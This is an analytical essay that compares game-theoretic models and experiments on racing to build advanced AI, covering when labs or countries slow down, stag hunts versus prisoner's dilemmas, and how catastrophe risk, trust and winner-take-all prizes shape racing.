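| **Speed doesn't affect the prize** | Waits if a month is worth 0.75%; 0.33% of compute; 12% chance | Waits if a month is worth 0.25%; 0.06% of compute; 6% chance |

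The top left cell is the race, and the bottom right matches the common rule. The racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, compared with 69 under the common rule. The common rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 5.8 percent, or to 4.1 percent if every lab also had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety.

These speeds would maximize the labs' joint profits. A rule that also counted harm to the public could be stricter, although the public would wait longer for the benefits. A weaker common rule that could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months would achieve much less, leaving the chance of catastrophe at 47 percent.

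### How much is due to the contest?

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, so the contest seems to explain 91 percent of the gap. But removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterward closes the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

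The order matters because the effects of the two forces multiply. If a lab counts only a third of the hazard, a month must be worth three times as much before the lab will wait, whatever else it cares about. The contest multiplies that threshold by eleven. Labs put half their computing power into capability research when both forces act, but only a few percent when either acts alone. Quoting the 91 percent by itself would therefore be misleading, because it would suggest that the hazard externality hardly matters.

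The balance also changes if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which the common rule lowers to 3.8 percent. The contest then explains 69 percent of the gap if removed first and 20 percent if removed second. That averages to 44 percent, so the hazard externality explains more of the gap on average.

This happens because Gan adjusts the contest to produce the same racing speed in both cases. When a month of delay avoids less danger, a weaker contest is enough to explain why labs refuse to wait.

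### Where the numbers come from

Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75 percent, and the model produces the 69 months, the 5.8 percent, and the split between the two forces.

The assumed figures come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation that the AI Futures Project, a research group, published in August 2026. In the example, independent assessors estimate that a full-speed takeoff would last a year and a half and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. If the government used such assessments to cap the risk from each of the three leading companies, the total risk would fall to around 40 percent. The group says it chose the numbers "for the sake of example" and is "highly uncertain" about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

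Gan finds some outside support for 75 percent. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives the same figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The 25 percent comes from a group of forecasters who estimated the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of only 5 to 10 percent, but those aren't estimates for a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than AI development in general.

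The 40 percent figure matters almost as much, because it determines how quickly safety research reduces risk. Gan treats it as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues. But the AI Futures Project was describing a cap on risk, which a company could also meet by using safer methods or better monitoring. If safety knowledge grows at three quarters of the assumed rate, racing labs put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research and the risk reaches 89 percent.

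Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then chooses the contest sensitivity that makes this their best choice. Because the strength of the contest is also chosen rather than measured, the model can't test whether competition for a prize drives labs. It does show that if labs race this fast despite this much danger, impatience and the hazard externality aren't enough to explain why.

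For some inputs, no strength of contest makes the assumed racing speed an equilibrium:

- **The takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.** The same danger is then packed into less time, so hurrying through avoids more of it. Beyond a certain speed, going faster actually makes a further month of delay less valuable. Labs that others expect to race at half their capacity would do better either slowing almost to a stop or racing flat out.
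- **The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent.** Impatience and the hazard externality are then enough to push labs past the assumed speed without any contest.
- **A pause does too little good**, leaving a risk above about 49 percent instead of 40.
- **State hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the total.** Time spent waiting is then itself too dangerous.

These failures don't mean that labs would stop racing. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength and shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, the labs race harder, at 95 percent of their computing power. But the calibration breaks down at takeoff lengths that include some of the median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, which run from 9 to 18 months.

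The 69-month figure is also fragile because it depends on rapid growth in computing power, a weakness the sensitivity tests don't fully capture. A lab using 0.06 percent of its computing power for capability research can still finish because its computing power doubles every six months and is nearly 3,000 times larger by the end. Investors seem unlikely to pay for such growth for almost six years while labs use so little of it for capability research. The conclusion that a common rule would slow development a lot holds up across Gan's tests, but the exact number of months deserves little weight.

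### More firms in the race

Both models imply that adding competitors usually raises the risk of catastrophe. With two labs instead of three, the takeoff period in Gan's model lasts about 28 months and carries a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. With four or five labs, it lasts under 15 months and the chance is 81 percent. Each extra lab gives the others another rival to take the prize from, and each lab takes a smaller share of the hazard into account.

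This calculation assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own full hazard, individual labs may slow down as the field grows. Total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, which cover up to five labs.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and a catastrophe is more likely when it arrives. Gan instead gives each new lab its own computing power, so the two results rest on different assumptions about resources.

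Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

A made-up example shows how having a rival can make it rational to accept more risk. Suppose successful AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, a catastrophe means a loss of 20 to every firm, and there is a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. A firm that raced alone could expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, which is worse than the zero it would get if nobody built AGI. But if two other firms are already racing, a third can expect −8 if it stays out and −6 if it joins with a one-in-three chance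 of winning. It will join unless its entry raises the chance of catastrophe above about 49 percent. The situation is a stag hunt, because all three firms would prefer that nobody built AGI and each would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that with few competitors, extra resources may improve safety because firms can spend more on both safety and speed. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this possibility because its teams have no budgets.

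Bueno de Mesquita thinks the model can help explain why AI executives warn about the danger and ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A firm in such a race can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone. That fits what Amodei and other executives said about pacing in September 2026. But a firm that wanted credit for caution and expected no rule to pass could say the same things, so their statements alone aren't enough to tell which of them would accept a binding limit.

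## Does a worse catastrophe make rivals stop?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competing teams take more care as catastrophe gets worse relative to losing. Results from newer models seem to differ on whether a bad enough catastrophe would make rivals stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) finds that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that restraint can hold once the catastrophe is severe enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model, a high enough risk rules out constant racing.

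These results are mostly consistent. A worse catastrophe gives a developer a reason to stop only if stopping makes the catastrophe less likely. Stopping may achieve very little if a rival will build the same system anyway, and the models make different assumptions about how much it achieves.

### One game at two levels of risk

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, gives an example in which two countries each decide whether to build a superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a rival who builds safely is worth −1, and a catastrophe is worth −9 to both. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Only the winner's system matters, because it can block any later one.

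The table shows country A's expected payoffs. The last column makes the catastrophe eleven times as bad.

| | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance | 20% chance, catastrophe worth −99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A builds, B holds back** | 0.5 | −1.0 | −19.0 |
| **Both hold back** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Both build** | −0.45 | −1.8 | −19.8 |
| **A holds back, B builds** | −1.4 | −2.6 | −20.6 |

At 5 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because A does better by building regardless of what B does, even though both would prefer that nobody built. At 20 percent, it is a stag hunt, because A does better by matching B's choice to build or hold back.

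The game changes type when building alone stops being worthwhile. If $G$ is the gain from winning and $L$ the loss in a catastrophe, that happens at

$$p^* = \frac{G}{G+L} = \frac{1}{1+9} = 10\%.$$

This is the break-even risk for an actor with no rival, since a country whose rival holds back is in the same position.

Now suppose B is going to build anyway. With $D$ as the loss from losing safely, A gains

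$$(1-p)\,\frac{G+D}{2}$$

by building too. That comes to 0.95 at a 5 percent risk and 0.8 at 20 percent. It is still 0.8 in the last column, because $L$ doesn't appear in the formula. A faces the catastrophe whether it builds or not, so the only thing its choice affects is who wins if things go well. A more likely catastrophe shrinks the gain, since the prize is then less likely to arrive, but the gain stays above zero unless catastrophe is certain.

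Compton's remark about accepting Nazi slavery assumed that holding back would keep the atmosphere safe. If Germany were going to test the same kind of bomb anyway, holding back would have exposed the world to both Nazi rule and the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

### Tan's suicide region

Tan finds the same cancellation in a model of two countries deciding when to deploy AGI. Let $V$ be the value of AGI, $I$ the cost of deploying it, and $f$ the share of the value that goes to the country that comes second. The leader can expect

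$$(1-p)(1-f)V - pL - I,$$

and the follower can expect

$$(1-p)fV - pL.$$

Both expressions contain the expected loss from catastrophe, $pL$. Setting them equal removes it, which gives the value of AGI above which a country would rather lead than follow:

$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1-p)(1-2f)}.$$

Tan calls this the preemption threshold. A country that deployed only when it expected to gain would wait for the leader's payoff to become positive, which happens at the "survival threshold":

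$$V_S = \frac{I+pL}{(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The *suicide region* lies between the two. In it, a country deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more by coming second. Suppose $I$ is 1, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, each country loses 9 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes everything. The region then covers AGI values from 1.25 to 3.5. If AGI is worth 2, the leader's expected payoff is −1.2 and the follower's is −1.8, so both hurry to lead.

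Raising the loss in a catastrophe from 9 to 99 moves the survival threshold to 26 and leaves the preemption threshold at 1.25. As Tan emphasizes, a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region, but it doesn't cause any extra deployments. The region widens because deployments that would have been worth the risk no longer are, and the countries go ahead with them anyway.

The probability of catastrophe still matters, because only the size of the loss cancels out. If the probability rises from 20 to 50 percent, the preemption threshold rises from 1.25 to 2, so countries wait for a larger prize. This weakens Tan's argument about "warning shots," limited AI disasters that might frighten governments into caution. Tan expects them to do little unless governments respond by changing the payoffs, because they mainly raise estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be. But a real accident would probably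 also raise estimates of how likely one is, and it might convince each government that the other was frightened too.

The cancellation also requires both countries to be equally dangerous. Suppose a country believes that its own AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30 percent chance. Leading now seems to prevent some of the danger, and Tan calls the value of doing so the "saviour premium":

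$$L\,(p_{\text{rival}} - p_{\text{self}}).$$

With a loss of 9, the premium is 0.9 and the preemption threshold falls from 1.25 to about 0.13. With any loss above 10, the country would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing at all, just to keep its rival from going first. A worse catastrophe then speeds up the race, and both countries can believe that they are the careful one. (The same formula implies that a country that trusted its rival's safety work more than its own would slow down as the stakes rose, but this is probably a rarer belief among people who build AI.)

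### How much trust is enough?

Tan's threshold compares leading with following. It leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys.

Abraham and colleagues include that possibility. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance $x$ of finishing first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost $c$. When its rival stays at the baseline, a country does better by staying there too if

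$$c > (0.5-x)(A-B).$$

Suppose $A$ is 10, $B$ is 2 and $x$ is 0.25. The right-hand side is then 2. The loss from catastrophe doesn't have to exceed the whole first-mover advantage of 8, because accelerating only raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent.

If the rival accelerates, though, both countries suffer $c$ whether or not the other country accelerates too. Accelerating then raises a country's payoff by 2, however large $c$ is, so Tan's cancellation also occurs in this model. A large $c$ makes joint restraint stable, but joint acceleration remains stable too.

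What a country should do therefore depends on what it expects. If $b$ is the chance that the rival will hold back, holding back is better on average when

$$b\,c > (0.5-x)(A-B).$$

A country needs to be at least 40 percent confident that its rival will hold back if the catastrophe has a cost of 5, but only 10 percent confident if the cost is 20. In the example from the August post, the required confidence is about 90 percent when the risk is 11 percent, just past the point where the game becomes a stag hunt. It falls to 44 percent at a 20 percent risk, and to 4 percent if the catastrophe is also eleven times as bad. A worse catastrophe greatly reduces how much trust a country needs in order to hold back, but a country that is certain its rival will race still won't hold back.

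Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, and that once a race is under way, the rival accelerates by default. That amounts to assuming $b$ is close to zero. Tan also accepts that a leader who could verify that its rival was years from deployment would go back to asking whether deployment was worthwhile. So Tan agrees with Abraham and colleagues about what a country should do given its beliefs about the rival, but disagrees about which beliefs are realistic.

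People who favor racing often argue that the rival won't stop. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful." He may be right, but then the case for racing rests on a judgment about Chinese and American politics, and showing that the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is low doesn't support racing when the risk is high.

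Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify racing to build superintelligence are reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments care most about survival. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat every army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state should prefer that nobody builds one, and they call this situation a "trust dilemma," another name for a stag hunt.

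They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too.

In another of their examples, holding back requires far more trust. The United States believes its own project has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control. It also believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build a superintelligence if the United States doesn't. It regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China wouldn't build.

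The difference comes mostly from how bad it is to lose. The August post correctly points out that fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, since the 10 percent threshold doesn't depend on it. But at a 20 percent risk, making defeat as bad as catastrophe raises the required confidence from 44 to 80 percent, so a government that dreads defeat needs much better evidence before it holds back.

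Races also last for years, and developers make money along the way. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. Suppose the chance is 10 percent and the cost of catastrophe is 5, so that restraint would be stable in a single round. If countries commit to one strategy until AGI arrives, restraint breaks down when accelerating alone earns at least 0.33 more per round than joint restraint. But if careful development earns more in the meantime, because customers prefer reliable systems, restraint may hold even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

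### When slowing down alone reduces the danger

So far, a second project has added nothing to the risk. This is a strong assumption, and the cancellation depends on it.

In the August example with a 20 percent risk, if B is certain to build, A does better by holding back whenever its own project would raise the chance of catastrophe by more than 8.9 percentage points. If each project could cause a catastrophe independently, two projects would carry a 36 percent risk, and A would get −3.24 by building and −2.6 by holding back. A would also hold back if B did, so neither country would build.

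The size of the catastrophe now matters a great deal. When the loss from a catastrophe is 99 instead of 9, an increase in risk of only 0.8 percentage points is enough to keep A out. So Tan's result is fragile in the cases where it is most alarming, because when the loss is that large, even a small increase in risk outweighs the prize.

Nobody knows how much a second project adds to the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, a third lab raises that risk by 22 percentage points, partly because every lab speeds up. This suggests that a second project could also add a lot. But a country that thinks it is more careful than its rival may expect its own entry to lower the risk.

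In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a country can also reduce the risk somewhat by acting alone. Each of two states either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or "pauses." A paused state takes full precautions, which slow it down, but it can still win. If the two states are equally capable and luck plays only a small part, a state that pauses while the other races has an 18 percent chance of winning, and its victory would be safe. Pausing therefore lowers the total chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent.

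Let $s$ be the chance that a racing state's victory is safe (0.85), $W$ the winner's prize, $C$ the cost of losing control, and $Q$ the chance that the other state wins if both do the same thing. The boost from racing is $B = (1-s)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ measures how much luck matters. A state pauses in response to a pause if

$$C \geq \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-B}\right)Q - 1,$$

and it pauses even if the other state races when

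$$C \geq \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{B}-1\right)Q - 1.$$

Two equal states would need these costs, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely:

| | Pauses if the other pauses | Pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, little luck** ($W=1$, $\sigma=0.1$) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Winner takes all, more luck** ($W=1$, $\sigma=0.2$) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **Smaller prize, little luck** ($W=0.7$, $\sigma=0.1$) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

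The paper divides the possibilities into four "worlds." In the top row, two equal states are in Preemption when the cost is below 1.6, and both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where each pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, and both pause.

The fourth world, Subversion, occurs when one state is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both did the same thing. With a winner-takes-all prize and little luck, the frontrunner pauses whatever the other does once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1.4. The state behind keeps racing until the harm reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. So when the harm is 2, the frontrunner pauses while the state behind races.

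*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments may be moving toward a moratorium, and cites open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are reasonable signs that people take the danger more seriously. They don't show how close any government is to the threshold at which it would stop racing, because nobody has measured how a government weighs losing control against losing the race.

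Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar pattern for firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$, which is below the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ with its own progress and shrink at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. The *effective hazard* $\lambda$ is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as costly as the actual, changing rate does. There are three regimes:

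- **$\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$:** Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent joint pacing is not.
- **$\lambda$ between the two cutoffs:** Both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- **$\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$:** Pacing is an equilibrium, and a strategy of always racing is not.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5, so racing is better for both when the hazard is below 0.5. A firm whose rival races regardless gives up more by slowing down, because it loses the full benefit of its own progress, which is 1. Between 0.5 and 1, firms would rather pace together but won't slow down for a rival that never does. In one of the paper's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by pacing until its rival catches up (both relative to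 its initial profits).

Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing. The danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so the leader's restraint protects both firms until the rival catches up. A follower can't reduce the danger by slowing down, and Tan's cancellation still roughly applies to it. Even in the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops at top speed until it catches up.

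Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth. But even in the pacing equilibrium, the leader keeps racing if technology is already far ahead of safety research, since pausing would mean years of lost growth and continued exposure to danger from the systems it already has. If firms can hide their newest models for a time, joint racing can remain an equilibrium at any level of hazard.

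In Fudenberg and Koh's model, "high risk" also means that a disaster is likely, whereas Tan varies how much damage it does. The firms count only their own lost profits, so they would behave the same way if the disaster killed a million more people.

### Stopping first

A developer might also stop to change what its rival does. Suppose that in the August example A stops permanently and B can see this. B now chooses between building alone and a joint pause. At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, building alone is worth −1.0 to B, so B stops too. At 5 percent it is worth 0.5, so B builds and A ends up with −1.4. B's decision now depends on the full expected loss from a catastrophe, which canceled out when B expected A to build.

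In Fudenberg and Koh's July 2026 model, a firm that stops development can't restart. Past a certain level of technology, each firm would stop if the other had. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately and each knows that the other is rational, development never goes beyond that level, because a firm that is thinking of stopping knows that its rival will notice and follow.

They then suppose that each firm suspects the other may be a type that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what each expects. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster news that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, because it also means a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can destroy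 the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and only much faster news restores it.

AI executives have described preferences of this kind. Fudenberg and Koh recount that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both meant what they said, they were describing a stag hunt in which $b$ was too low.

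This model's result depends heavily on the assumption that a company that stops does so permanently. A real company that paused could start again within weeks, so its rivals would have less reason to pause too.

### Is winning worth that much?

The pressure to race also depends on how much better it is to come first. In Tan's example with a catastrophe loss of 9, if the follower would still get 40 percent of AGI's value, the preemption threshold rises from 1.25 to 6.25. That is above the survival threshold of about 5.8, so the suicide region disappears. With a loss of 99, the region would still exist, but countries would wait for a prize five times as large before entering it. A very large prize can increase the pressure to race, as it does above the critical market size in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

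There are good reasons to doubt that the winner would take everything. Katzke and Futerman point out that a decisive military advantage would require a very rapid jump in capability and a system that could overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. If progress were gradual, knowledge would spread across borders and rivals could keep up. Rivals would also see a decisive lead coming and could try to stop it. Abraham and colleagues add that the country in second place might do better than the leader, by learning from the leader's work without paying for it. Advanced economies can also benefit from AI invented elsewhere, as most countries already do.

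These doubts are stronger for a commercial lead of a few months than for a system that can rapidly improve itself. A government can't rule out rapid self-improvement, but Katzke and Futerman argue that this is also when loss of control is most likely, because safety methods would have little time to catch up. A government that races because it expects rapid self-improvement should therefore also expect a higher chance of catastrophe. If it expects gradual progress, it has less to fear both from its own AI and from coming second.

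## Do people in a race respond to the danger or to their rival?

In the models above, each side knows its payoffs and picks the best reply to what it expects the other to do. Real people may misjudge the danger, copy a rival without calculating, or talk themselves into taking a risk. Psychologists and economists have studied risk-taking for decades, but rarely in races where hurrying is dangerous.

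### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran one of the few direct tests of this question in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people recruited online and analyzed the choices of 338 participants. Each participant played a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, worth 1 step, and an unsafe move, worth 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

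The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points in each round. They got 1 point each if both made the safe move and 2 points each if both made the unsafe move. If their moves differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 points and the safe player got 0.6.

Only the winner risked a "setback", which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had played unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent chance of a setback.

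The table shows what a player would earn on average if both players made the same kind of move in every round:

| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player unsafe, rival safe** | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| **Both safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Both unsafe** | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| **Player safe, rival unsafe** | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent, the game is a deadlock, because unsafe play is better whatever the rival does and both players earn slightly more if neither is careful. At 60 and 90 percent, it is a stag hunt. Players could also mix safe and unsafe moves. A single unsafe move beats a rival who always plays safe, so even a cautious player in the 90 percent group had a reason to make one occasionally.

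Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: people would play safe more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and each person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither. Participants played unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups, even though a winner who played that way had a 34 percent chance of a setback in one group and 50 percent in the other.

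The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its members played unsafe 64 percent of the time. So people may have responded somewhat to the danger. But the difference is no longer statistically significant in a regression that accounts for players' backgrounds and partners' influence on each other. The groups also differed in makeup, with South Africans accounting for 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

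The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than the danger did. In a later, exploratory analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. For example, a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe after the rival played safe would have about a 70 percent chance after the rival played unsafe. The effect is smaller in the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, and it just misses statistical significance there (p = 0.057). That model gives each pair its own baseline, which may absorb some of the influence the two players had on each other.

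The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rests mainly on one coefficient with a p-value of 0.048, which rises to 0.11 if the model leaves out players' first moves. The coefficient also applies only after rounds in which both players had been safe. After rounds in which both had been unsafe, the estimates are reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again. Trailing players also had a good reason to take chances, since only winners could suffer a setback.

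Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition makes people less careful. Unsafe moves also paid more in every round, which would have tempted people even without a prize for winning.

The experiment's biggest limit is that the risk was private. The loser was safe, whereas in an AI catastrophe of the kind Tan models, the loser suffers as much as the winner. When Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies at the 90 percent level, the best was to start safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, this leaves a player half a step behind, which protects them from the setback in this experiment but wouldn't protect them in a shared catastrophe.

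If the risk were shared, players might take more risks, because holding back would no longer protect them from a reckless rival, or fewer, because they would be endangering somebody else. The experiment therefore doesn't test Tan's cancellation. It does give some evidence that, at least when the prize is £2, people in a race pay more attention to their rival's last move than to the size of the danger.

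### Losses and rare events

One reason to expect more risk-taking from whoever is behind is that people tend to gamble to avoid a loss. In a 1979 study, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble was worse on average, but 92 percent chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80 percent chose the certain 3,000. A government that considers first place its normal position may see second place as a loss and accept a danger that it would refuse if it had never been ahead. (Political scientists have used the same idea to explain leaders' choices in crises, including nuclear ones.)

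The laboratory result is solid. A 2020 replication in 19 countries found the same general pattern, though often in weaker form. But the questions involved hypothetical money, and an AI company's board may decide differently from a student filling in a questionnaire. The effect is also hard to distinguish from gambling for resurrection, which needs no psychological explanation. In the tournament studies that Fernández Domingos and Han cite, for example, people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win otherwise or when the winner took most of the prize, but a calculating player would do the same. Falling behind also doesn't always have the same effect. One of the studies found that weightlifters just behind the leaders attempted riskier lifts, while those far behind did not.

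Kahneman and Tversky also found that people often give a small chance of a large loss too much weight, which helps explain why they buy insurance. People who learn the odds from experience tend to give it too little. In a 2004 experiment by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, some participants read the odds and others learned them by sampling outcomes. About two thirds of those who read the odds accepted a small certain loss to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing about ten times as much. Only 28 percent of those who sampled did, partly because many had rarely or never seen the bad outcome.

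AI developers learn partly from experience, and each uneventful release could make the next one feel safer than it is. But neglect of rare events is a poor explanation for much of what happened in 2026, because several of the people building AI said publicly that the chance of disaster was 10 percent or more.

### Convenient beliefs

People also tend to believe what suits them. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of participants read the same case file and tried to settle a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Of the pairs who learned which side they were on before reading the file, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of those who learned afterward. Knowing their role beforehand seems to have changed how people read the evidence.

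An AI researcher with a high salary, shares in the company and an interesting job has more reason than those participants to read the evidence favorably. But the experimenters assigned the roles, and AI researchers choose their jobs, so if the staff of AI companies are more optimistic than other experts, that may be because optimists apply. The simplest version of the theory predicts that the staff would play down the danger, but many have emphasized it. They could just as conveniently believe that their own company handles the danger better than other companies do, and they could believe this and still be frightened.

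### When the most optimistic actor decides

Even if nobody's judgment is biased, a group can take too many risks when any member can act alone. Bostrom and two colleagues named this the *unilateralist's curse* in 2016. Suppose releasing a certain system would be a mistake, and each of $N$ labs has an independent chance $q$ of wrongly thinking it a good idea. The chance that at least one lab releases it is

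$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

If $q$, the chance that a single lab makes the mistake, is 10 percent, the chance that at least one of five independent labs makes it is about 41 percent. The outcome depends on the most optimistic lab, which is also the one most likely to have underestimated the danger.

The best evidence is indirect and comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who overestimated the prize the most. In a 1983 experiment, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins, each worth $8. The average guess of a jar's value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

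The arithmetic of the curse is sound, but how much it matters for AI is uncertain. Labs read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, five labs would be no more dangerous than one in this respect. A lab can also learn from others' restraint. If four competent rivals have looked at a similar system and declined to release it, the fifth should ask what they know. Restraint is harder to recognize in a race, because a rival that hasn't released a system may just be slow.

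### Believing that one's own project is safer

The saviour premium is the extra value of going first for an actor that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Tan calls this the "unilateralist's curse", but Bostrom's related problem of that name has a different cause, since it requires neither rivalry nor a belief that one is safer than others. The premium grows with the loss from a catastrophe, so the people who fear disaster most may race hardest if they are sure the rival will deploy if they don't. The same fear could lead an executive who thought the rival might stop to hold back.

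Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of three AI leaders. Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk founded xAI as a corrective to companies he considered misguided, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has presented American leadership as a hedge against authoritarian AI. These statements would also appeal to investors and politicians, so they don't prove that fear of a rival's carelessness drives the companies.

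If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them must be wrong. People often make this kind of mistake. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 88 percent of American participants rated themselves safer than the median driver in the group. But people sometimes underrate themselves at tasks they find hard, and controlling a superintelligence is presumably hard. A lab may also have evidence that it is safer, such as better test results or a larger safety team. Its belief deserves more trust if outside assessors with access to both labs would agree.

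Even a safer lab has to stop its rival for going first to reduce the danger. Suppose a lab's system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, its rival's has a 30 percent chance, and the two risks are independent. If the lab's success keeps the rival from deploying, going first lowers the total risk from 30 to 20 percent. If the rival deploys anyway, the total rises to 44 percent. So going first reduces the danger only if a safe deployment would have at least a 58 percent chance of stopping the rival. A commercial product that is a few months ahead probably wouldn't stop a rival from deploying.

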